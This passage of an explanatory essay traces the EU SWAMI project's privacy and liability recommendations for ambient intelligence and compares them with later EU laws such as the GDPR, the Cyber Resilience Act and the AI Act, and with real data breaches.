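A person who sues for damages normally has to prove that the defendant was at fault and caused her harm. In the Florence bus crash, Mrs Klein's family would face a monitor manufacturer, an insurer, a tour company and a rescue service, each of which could blame the others. The partners wanted joint and several liability to be the default, so that a victim could claim the full amount from the provider she had dealt with. That provider could then recover money from the other firms responsible.

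They also considered strict liability, under which a producer pays for damage even if it was not at fault. A 1985 directive imposed this for defective products, but it was unclear whether these included downloaded software. Critics objected that no program is free of defects and that the threat of lawsuits could discourage experimental and life-saving applications. The partners took these objections seriously and leaned towards reversing the burden of proof, so that the provider would have to show it had not been careless. This is a sensible compromise, since usually only the provider has the records.

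For small losses, the partners suggested fixed damages like those in some American states, where the recipient of an unsolicited message could claim $200 without proving harm. Groups of consumers might also sue together, but the partners did not choose a particular form of group action because American-style class actions were controversial in Europe.

### Who was asked to act

Wright and colleagues addressed recommendations to the Commission, the member states, industry, civil society organisations, academia and individuals. *Recommendations for stakeholders* (Ahonen, 2008), another chapter of the book, also contains specific proposals for particular groups.

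*Safeguards* recommends that governments properly ratify the Cybercrime Convention and that the Commission consider whether everyone should have access to certain ambient services, possibly with free emergency help. It also recommends that employers negotiate surveillance systems with labour organisations before installing them, and that consumer groups press for fairer contracts and join the industry platforms where companies plan new technology.

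The partners wanted industry to introduce the technical safeguards, preferably voluntarily. They argued that safer products would attract customers and avoid bad publicity. Yet in the legal part of the same chapter, they reported that industry saw no economic reason to adopt privacy-enhancing technology. They took a more convincing argument from the security expert Bruce Schneier, who held that vendors would fix their software only when it was in their financial interest, and that liability could make it so. If every competitor faced the same liability, none would lose much by spending more on security.

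### Digital territories

IPTS meanwhile broadened its earlier idea of a virtual residence. Daskala and Maghiros, who also worked on the SWAMI book, started from the way people manage privacy in physical space, by moving closer or further away and recognising when they are entering someone else's property. To let people do the same with data, IPTS proposed "digital territories" with four components.

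The **bubble** contains a person's data and her rules for what may enter or leave. Like a cell membrane, it allows exchange in both directions. It can grow or shrink depending on the information, what she wants to do and how much she trusts her surroundings. **Borders** enforce those rules and shift when the rules change. **Markers** make the borders visible to others, as a "Keep Out!" sign does in a garden. Login screens and "private" labels on folders are markers. **Bridges** connect the physical and digital worlds. An RFID implant, one of the report's examples of future technology, would connect a person's body to her digital territory.

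A personal territory covers an individual's data and online identities, while a group territory belongs to people with a common interest or purpose. Public territories are open to almost everyone, and Daskala and Maghiros thought protecting that openness was as important as protecting private space. The virtual residence became a special case, combining the territories of everyone in a household. The two suggested it as a possible first application because its problems seemed easier to solve.

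The SWAMI partners supported the idea and proposed adding legal protections, including a requirement for something like a search warrant before the state could enter, and technical defences that the law might enforce. This would close the gap in protection for letters stored on a distant server. It is less clear how the idea would work on a street, where other people own the sensors and several bubbles overlap. A dishonest company could also ignore a marker showing that data is private. Daskala and Maghiros presented their work as an introduction to the concept and called for more research.

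### How useful was the advice?

Collecting less data can make a service worse. The partners acknowledged this and were prepared to accept less accurate data in exchange for less intrusive sensors. They also admitted that it is hard to decide how much data an application needs, and asked whether it might be better to accept extensive collection and give people more control over how the data is used. They never fully settled the question. A few bad guesses by a music player are worth accepting for the sake of privacy, but in a health monitor they could be fatal, and the exception for safety uses allows for that.

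In his review of the book, *Safeguards in a World of Ambient Intelligence*, Graux (2009) praised the scenarios as recognisable and credible. He found the recommendations comprehensive but generic, and harder to turn into practical decisions because they were no longer tied to the stories. This criticism is fair for much of the list, especially the calls for awareness and further research. It is less fair for the proposals to give tags a new number after a sale and to reverse the burden of proof, which an engineer or a legislator could act on. The larger problem is that the recommendations were not ranked by priority. The partners described their legal safeguards as general options to stimulate discussion, which would not have helped a ministry that could fund only a few of them decide which to choose.

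Another reviewer, van den Broek (2011), found the book well balanced but "a little EU-biased". The partners had said that their legal analysis relied mostly on European law. They knew that many companies serving Europeans would be based elsewhere, and that the EU's rules on which court hears a case did not always apply to them.

There was also some disagreement about when to regulate. The Fraunhofer institute, which coordinated SWAMI, advised against early regulation, although the team had listed many gaps in the law. The two positions are compatible if legislators fix general rules on data protection and liability but wait before writing rules for individual devices. The partners took roughly this approach to RFID. They saw no need for legislation to support the technology, and wanted research on whether privacy required any. However, a later law cannot easily add access control to millions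 of cheap tags already in people's clothes. The partners wrote that RFID, biometrics and surveillance systems were already in use, and that it was "clearly not too soon" to start on safeguards.

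## What became of the warnings and recommendations, 2009 to 2026

The European Union has since adopted rules that resemble many of the SWAMI proposals. Most came ten years or more after the project ended, when few people in Brussels still spoke of ambient intelligence. In *The AMI innovation narrative*, Gunnarsdóttir and Arribas-Ayllon concluded that the vision's original promise of intelligence had largely failed. They quoted a 2010 article by José and colleagues, who had expected a growing body of solved problems by then. Instead, researchers were still building the systems in the scenarios, very often from scratch.

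SWAMI's review had found that much of the field assumed a single user. A shop window in a laboratory at Philips, where the term "ambient intelligence" originated in 1998, had this problem. A sensor tracked a shopper's eyes, and the window displayed the shoes she was looking at. But people often shop in pairs, and the system could not determine whose eyes to follow. Emile Aarts, the Philips scientist who did most to promote ambient intelligence, took such criticism well. In a foreword to the SWAMI book, he called the group's work "of utmost importance" and admitted that his field had mostly emphasised what the technology could do.

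The European Commission kept much of the ambient intelligence vision under the name "Internet of Things". Its *Early Challenges regarding the "Internet of Things"* (2008) described an "almost invisible infrastructure" of connected objects, from banknotes to bicycles, with RFID as the first example. IPTS also lost its name in 2016, when the JRC replaced its institutes with directorates organised by subject, although the Seville site stayed open.

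### From RFID tags to impact assessments

The European Commission acted first on RFID. Its *Impact Assessment* (2009) included a forecast that sales of simple tags in Europe would grow 600-fold by 2022. The cheapest tags then cost 14 to 18 cents, and at that price could include few security features. Public campaigns had already stopped trials by Benetton, Gillette and Tesco. In a 2005 survey, 59% of European respondents worried that others would use their data, although only 18% had heard of RFID.

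The European Commission (2009) then recommended that anyone running an RFID system assess its effects on privacy and give the results to the authorities at least six weeks before starting. It also recommended that shops deactivate or remove a tag that threatened privacy unless the customer agreed to keep it working, which EUbusiness' *RFID* describes as an "opt-in" approach. This would have prevented the burglary in the first dark scenario, but the recommendation was not binding, and it let a shop leave its tags active if the shop's own assessment found no likely threat.

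Companies, regulators and campaigners took almost two years to agree how to carry out the assessments. According to Silicon UK, work began in May 2009 and a first report followed nearly a year later. The data protection authorities rejected it, partly because it had no proper method for identifying risks. Under the final framework, signed in April 2011, a company first asks whether its system handles personal data and whether people will carry the tags. The answers determine whether it needs a full assessment, a smaller one or none.

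The European Data Protection Supervisor, who advises the EU institutions on privacy, doubted that voluntary rules would be enough. The digital rights network EDRi reported that in 2010 he urged the Commission to be ready to propose legislation on RFID if the existing rules failed. The Commission instead proposed the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018.

Article 35 of the GDPR requires an impact assessment when a use of personal data is likely to create a high risk, for example through large-scale monitoring of a public place. The organisation must describe what it plans, show that this is necessary and proportionate, and set out the risks and its measures against them. If a high risk remains, Article 36 requires it to consult the data protection authority, which can forbid the project. The SWAMI partners had left open who would judge a bad result, and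 giving that role to the authority is a reasonable answer. They wanted manufacturers to make the assessment, but the GDPR places the duty on whoever decides how to use the data. A company can therefore sell a sensor without assessing what its customers might do with it.

### Defaults and the number on the coat

Article 25 of the GDPR makes privacy by design a legal duty. Organisations must build safeguards such as pseudonyms into their systems, and by default they may use only the data each purpose requires. The default matters most because, as Punie warned in 2003, people rarely change default settings. This duty also falls on the organisation using the data, and the regulation only encourages manufacturers to help.

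The partners had also asked whether the law protects a person whom a system recognises only by the tag number on their coat. The GDPR's preamble partly settles this. It lists RFID tags among the identifiers that can be used to profile and identify people, and treats "singling out" a person as a way of identifying them.

That answer came into doubt in November 2025, when the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. Under its new definition of personal data, information would not necessarily be personal for a company just because somebody else could identify the person. A shop tracking the coat could have argued that it had no means of identifying the wearer. The supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, warned that the change "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data" (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital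 Omnibus*, October 2026).

The member states rejected the new definition in their negotiating position, announced on 21 October in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). According to the Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026), they also want to clarify when a person counts as identifiable, and to allow some use of sensitive data for AI and for biometric identity checks. Parliament still had to agree its own position. The package was still a proposal in mid-November, according to *Digitaler Omnibus*, a collection of reports on the German news site netzpolitik.org. One of those reports notes that the Commission had made no comprehensive impact assessment of the package, which would also revise the rules on privacy impact assessments.

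### Liability and device security

Article 82 of the GDPR largely matches the partners' proposals on joint liability and the burden of proof for misuse of personal data. An organisation involved in a breach of the rules must compensate the victim in full unless it proves that it was in no way responsible. Once it has paid, it can recover a share from the others involved. Since June 2023, another directive has required member states to let approved bodies, such as consumer groups, sue on behalf of many people.

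The change is more limited for defective products. The 2024 Product Liability Directive settles the old question of whether software is a product by treating it as one, with an exception for free, non-commercial open-source programs. It is due to cover products sold from 9 December 2026. Victims must still prove a defect, the damage and the link between them, but a court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence and must presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. A court can also presume a defect or a causal link if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that the defect or link is likely.

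In the Florence bus crash, this would help Mrs Klein's family against the company that made her health monitor, but would do little against the insurer that refused to pay for the update. A loss of privacy by itself also does not give anyone a claim under the directive. The Commission had proposed a separate law to make it easier to sue over harm caused by AI, but announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal.

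The Cyber Resilience Act, also from 2024, comes closest to the partners' demands for safer devices. From 11 December 2027, manufacturers of connected products will have to ship them with secure default settings, limit the data they process, and provide security updates, normally for at least five years. Since September 2026, manufacturers have had to give an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product. The fines are up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, in line with Schneier's argument that companies fix software when neglect costs them money. The act would not cover a monitor sold as a medical device, because medical devices have their own rules.

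### Emotions, bodies and digital territories

The partners wanted to restrict sensors that measure the body to safety uses. The EU's AI Act has a narrower restriction. Since 2 February 2025 it has banned systems that infer people's emotions from biometric data at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* notes that the ban covers emotions but apparently not intentions, and that other emotion recognition systems count as high-risk. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the rules for these high-risk systems will apply only from 2 December 2027. Lawmakers postponed them partly because the technical standards were late.

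*Recital 18*, a part of the act's preamble reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, excludes pain and fatigue from the act's definition of emotions. An employer may therefore still use a camera to detect a tired driver, subject to data protection law. That is sensible for a bus company, but similar equipment could record how often an office worker yawns. The act also allows a shop to try to read its customers' moods, which the partners' proposal would have prevented.

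Digital territories have no direct counterpart in law, though parts of the idea do. The ePrivacy Directive of 2002 already described a person's phone or computer, and the information on it, as part of her private sphere. It generally requires consent before anyone stores or reads data there, which is why websites show cookie banners. In 2008 Germany's Constitutional Court recognised a right to the confidentiality and integrity of personal computer systems. The state may secretly search such a system only to avert a serious danger, and normally needs a judge's approval, much like the search warrant the partners wanted for digital territories.

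Both protections are tied to a device, so neither gives a person a "bubble" that stays with her as she passes other people's sensors. The first may also become weaker, because the Council wants to allow more access without consent, for instance to measure audiences or keep a device secure. In March 2026, EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* called the provisions on access to devices unresolved and urged lawmakers to reject the whole package.

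### How the scenarios compare with real events

The third scenario, about the theft of 16 million records from a data company, is set in 2017. That year hackers stole data on about 147 million people from Equifax, an American credit bureau. The company discovered the intrusion on 29 July and announced it on 7 September, nearly six weeks later, close to the few weeks of silence in the story. The main difference is that the fictional thieves were trusted employees, while the real ones exploited software that Equifax had failed to update. In 2019 Equifax agreed to pay at least $575 million to settle with American authorities.

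IPTS warned Parliament about location data in 2003. In January 2025 an intruder copied files from Gravy Analytics, an American location-data broker. A sample posted online contained more than 30 million phone locations, including some at the White House and military bases. Much of the data appears to have come from advertising systems in ordinary apps.

Such systems can spread data without any theft. In October 2026, *Digitaler Omnibus* reported that Xandr, an advertising company owned by Microsoft, faced the largest data protection fine in Norway's history for passing sensitive data about users of Grindr, a gay dating app, to many other firms. This resembles the "data laundering" in the first scenario, although the laundering there began with spyware and Xandr was an established company.

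Voice assistants brought microphones into the home, much as the early scenarios had described. In January 2025 Apple agreed to pay $95 million to settle a lawsuit by users who claimed that its assistant, Siri, had recorded them when they had not called it and that the recordings had reached outsiders. Apple denied wrongdoing. Two months later, Amazon withdrew a setting that had let owners of some Echo speakers keep their voice recordings on the device, because its new AI features relied on processing in the cloud. The SWAMI partners had accepted that collecting less data might mean a worse service, but Amazon put the new features ahead of limiting data collection and made that choice for its customers.

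Glasses with cameras and AI are a harder case, because the people they record are mostly not customers. EssilorLuxottica, which makes them with Meta, sold more than seven million pairs in 2025. In 2024, two Harvard students sent video from a pair to a face-search website and used a language model to collect the results. They could identify some strangers within minutes and often find their home addresses. A small light shows when the glasses are filming, but by late 2025 a hobbyist was charging about $60 to disable it. The partners' proposal to limit video cameras to safety uses would have kept these glasses off the market.

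SWAMI was right about how carelessly companies would handle data and how little choice people would have, but less accurate about the equipment. In their 2008 book, the partners expected intelligence in every manufactured product "in the near future", down to the paint on the walls, and CORDIS's *Personal data protection vital to future civil liberties* described sensors no larger than a grain of sand. Clothing shops adopted RFID tags on a very large scale, but mainly to keep track of stock, and burglars do not seem to have started using tag readers. A phone is far more useful than a tag for following someone, because it transmits over long distances, is linked to the owner's accounts, and is charged by the owner every night.

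The stories include personal devices but focus less on a world where people buy most of the sensors themselves and advertising funds many of the services. Still, one of the partners' technical proposals, that personal devices keep changing their identifying numbers, suited phones well. Since 2014, iPhones have used random addresses when searching for wireless networks. This makes it harder for a shop to recognise a returning phone, although an app on the phone can still report its location.

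### Influence and resemblance

It is difficult to show that SWAMI caused any of these laws. The best evidence of influence concerns RFID, and it is stronger for IPTS than for SWAMI. The European Commission relied repeatedly on a 2007 JRC report about RFID, which IPTS published and Maghiros, a member of the SWAMI team, helped to edit. Yet the report's account of the privacy and security risks does not mention SWAMI. For impact assessments, the Commission pointed to experience in the member states and other countries, and to work by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

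Others had reached similar conclusions at about the same time. In an opinion on RFID, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2007) recalled that his annual report for 2005 had named RFID, biometrics and ambient intelligence as developments likely to have a major impact on data protection.

Some SWAMI partners took part in the debate before the GDPR. In 2011 and 2012 Trilateral Research and the Vrije Universiteit Brussel worked with the campaign group Privacy International on PIAF, a Commission-funded study of privacy impact assessments. They compared practice in countries such as Canada and Australia and recommended a European approach. The Commission published its proposal for the GDPR in January 2012, about halfway through the study, so PIAF may have helped the case for compulsory assessments, but the idea can hardly have come from it. The case for SWAMI's influence on the later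 laws on liability, device security and AI rests on their resemblance to its recommendations.

### Later dark scenarios

The scenario method spread more visibly than the recommendations, though again not always from SWAMI. In 2007 ENISA began developing a scenario-based way of studying future risks, which it applied to remote health monitoring in *Being diabetic in 2011*. Its next study, on air travel, is linked to the earlier work through Barbara Daskala, co-author of the IPTS report on digital territories, who had moved to the agency. The study followed three travellers through a future airport full of RFID and location services (Daskala, Clarke and Nilsson, 2010). ENISA combined the stories with a formal risk assessment, which partly supplied the ranking of dangers that SWAMI had left out.

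FESTOS, another EU-funded project, looked ahead to 2030. According to *Szenarien über Szenarien*, it asked the writer K. Steinmüller to turn its four threats into something like science fiction stories. One was about an attack by "cyber-insects", for which SWAMI's search for similar events in the press would probably have found nothing.

David Wright later adapted the method to artificial intelligence in SHERPA, an EU project on the ethics of AI that began in 2018. With Bernd Stahl and Tally Hatzakis, he described the approach in *Policy scenarios as an instrument for policymakers* (2020). The team wrote five stories set in 2025, on subjects including predictive policing, driverless cars and software that imitates people. As in SWAMI, each story came with an analysis of the motives behind the technology and its legal and social effects. Wright no longer wanted the stories to be uniformly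 dark, so they also covered benefits and obstacles. Each analysis ended with the steps policy-makers could take to reach a future they wanted.
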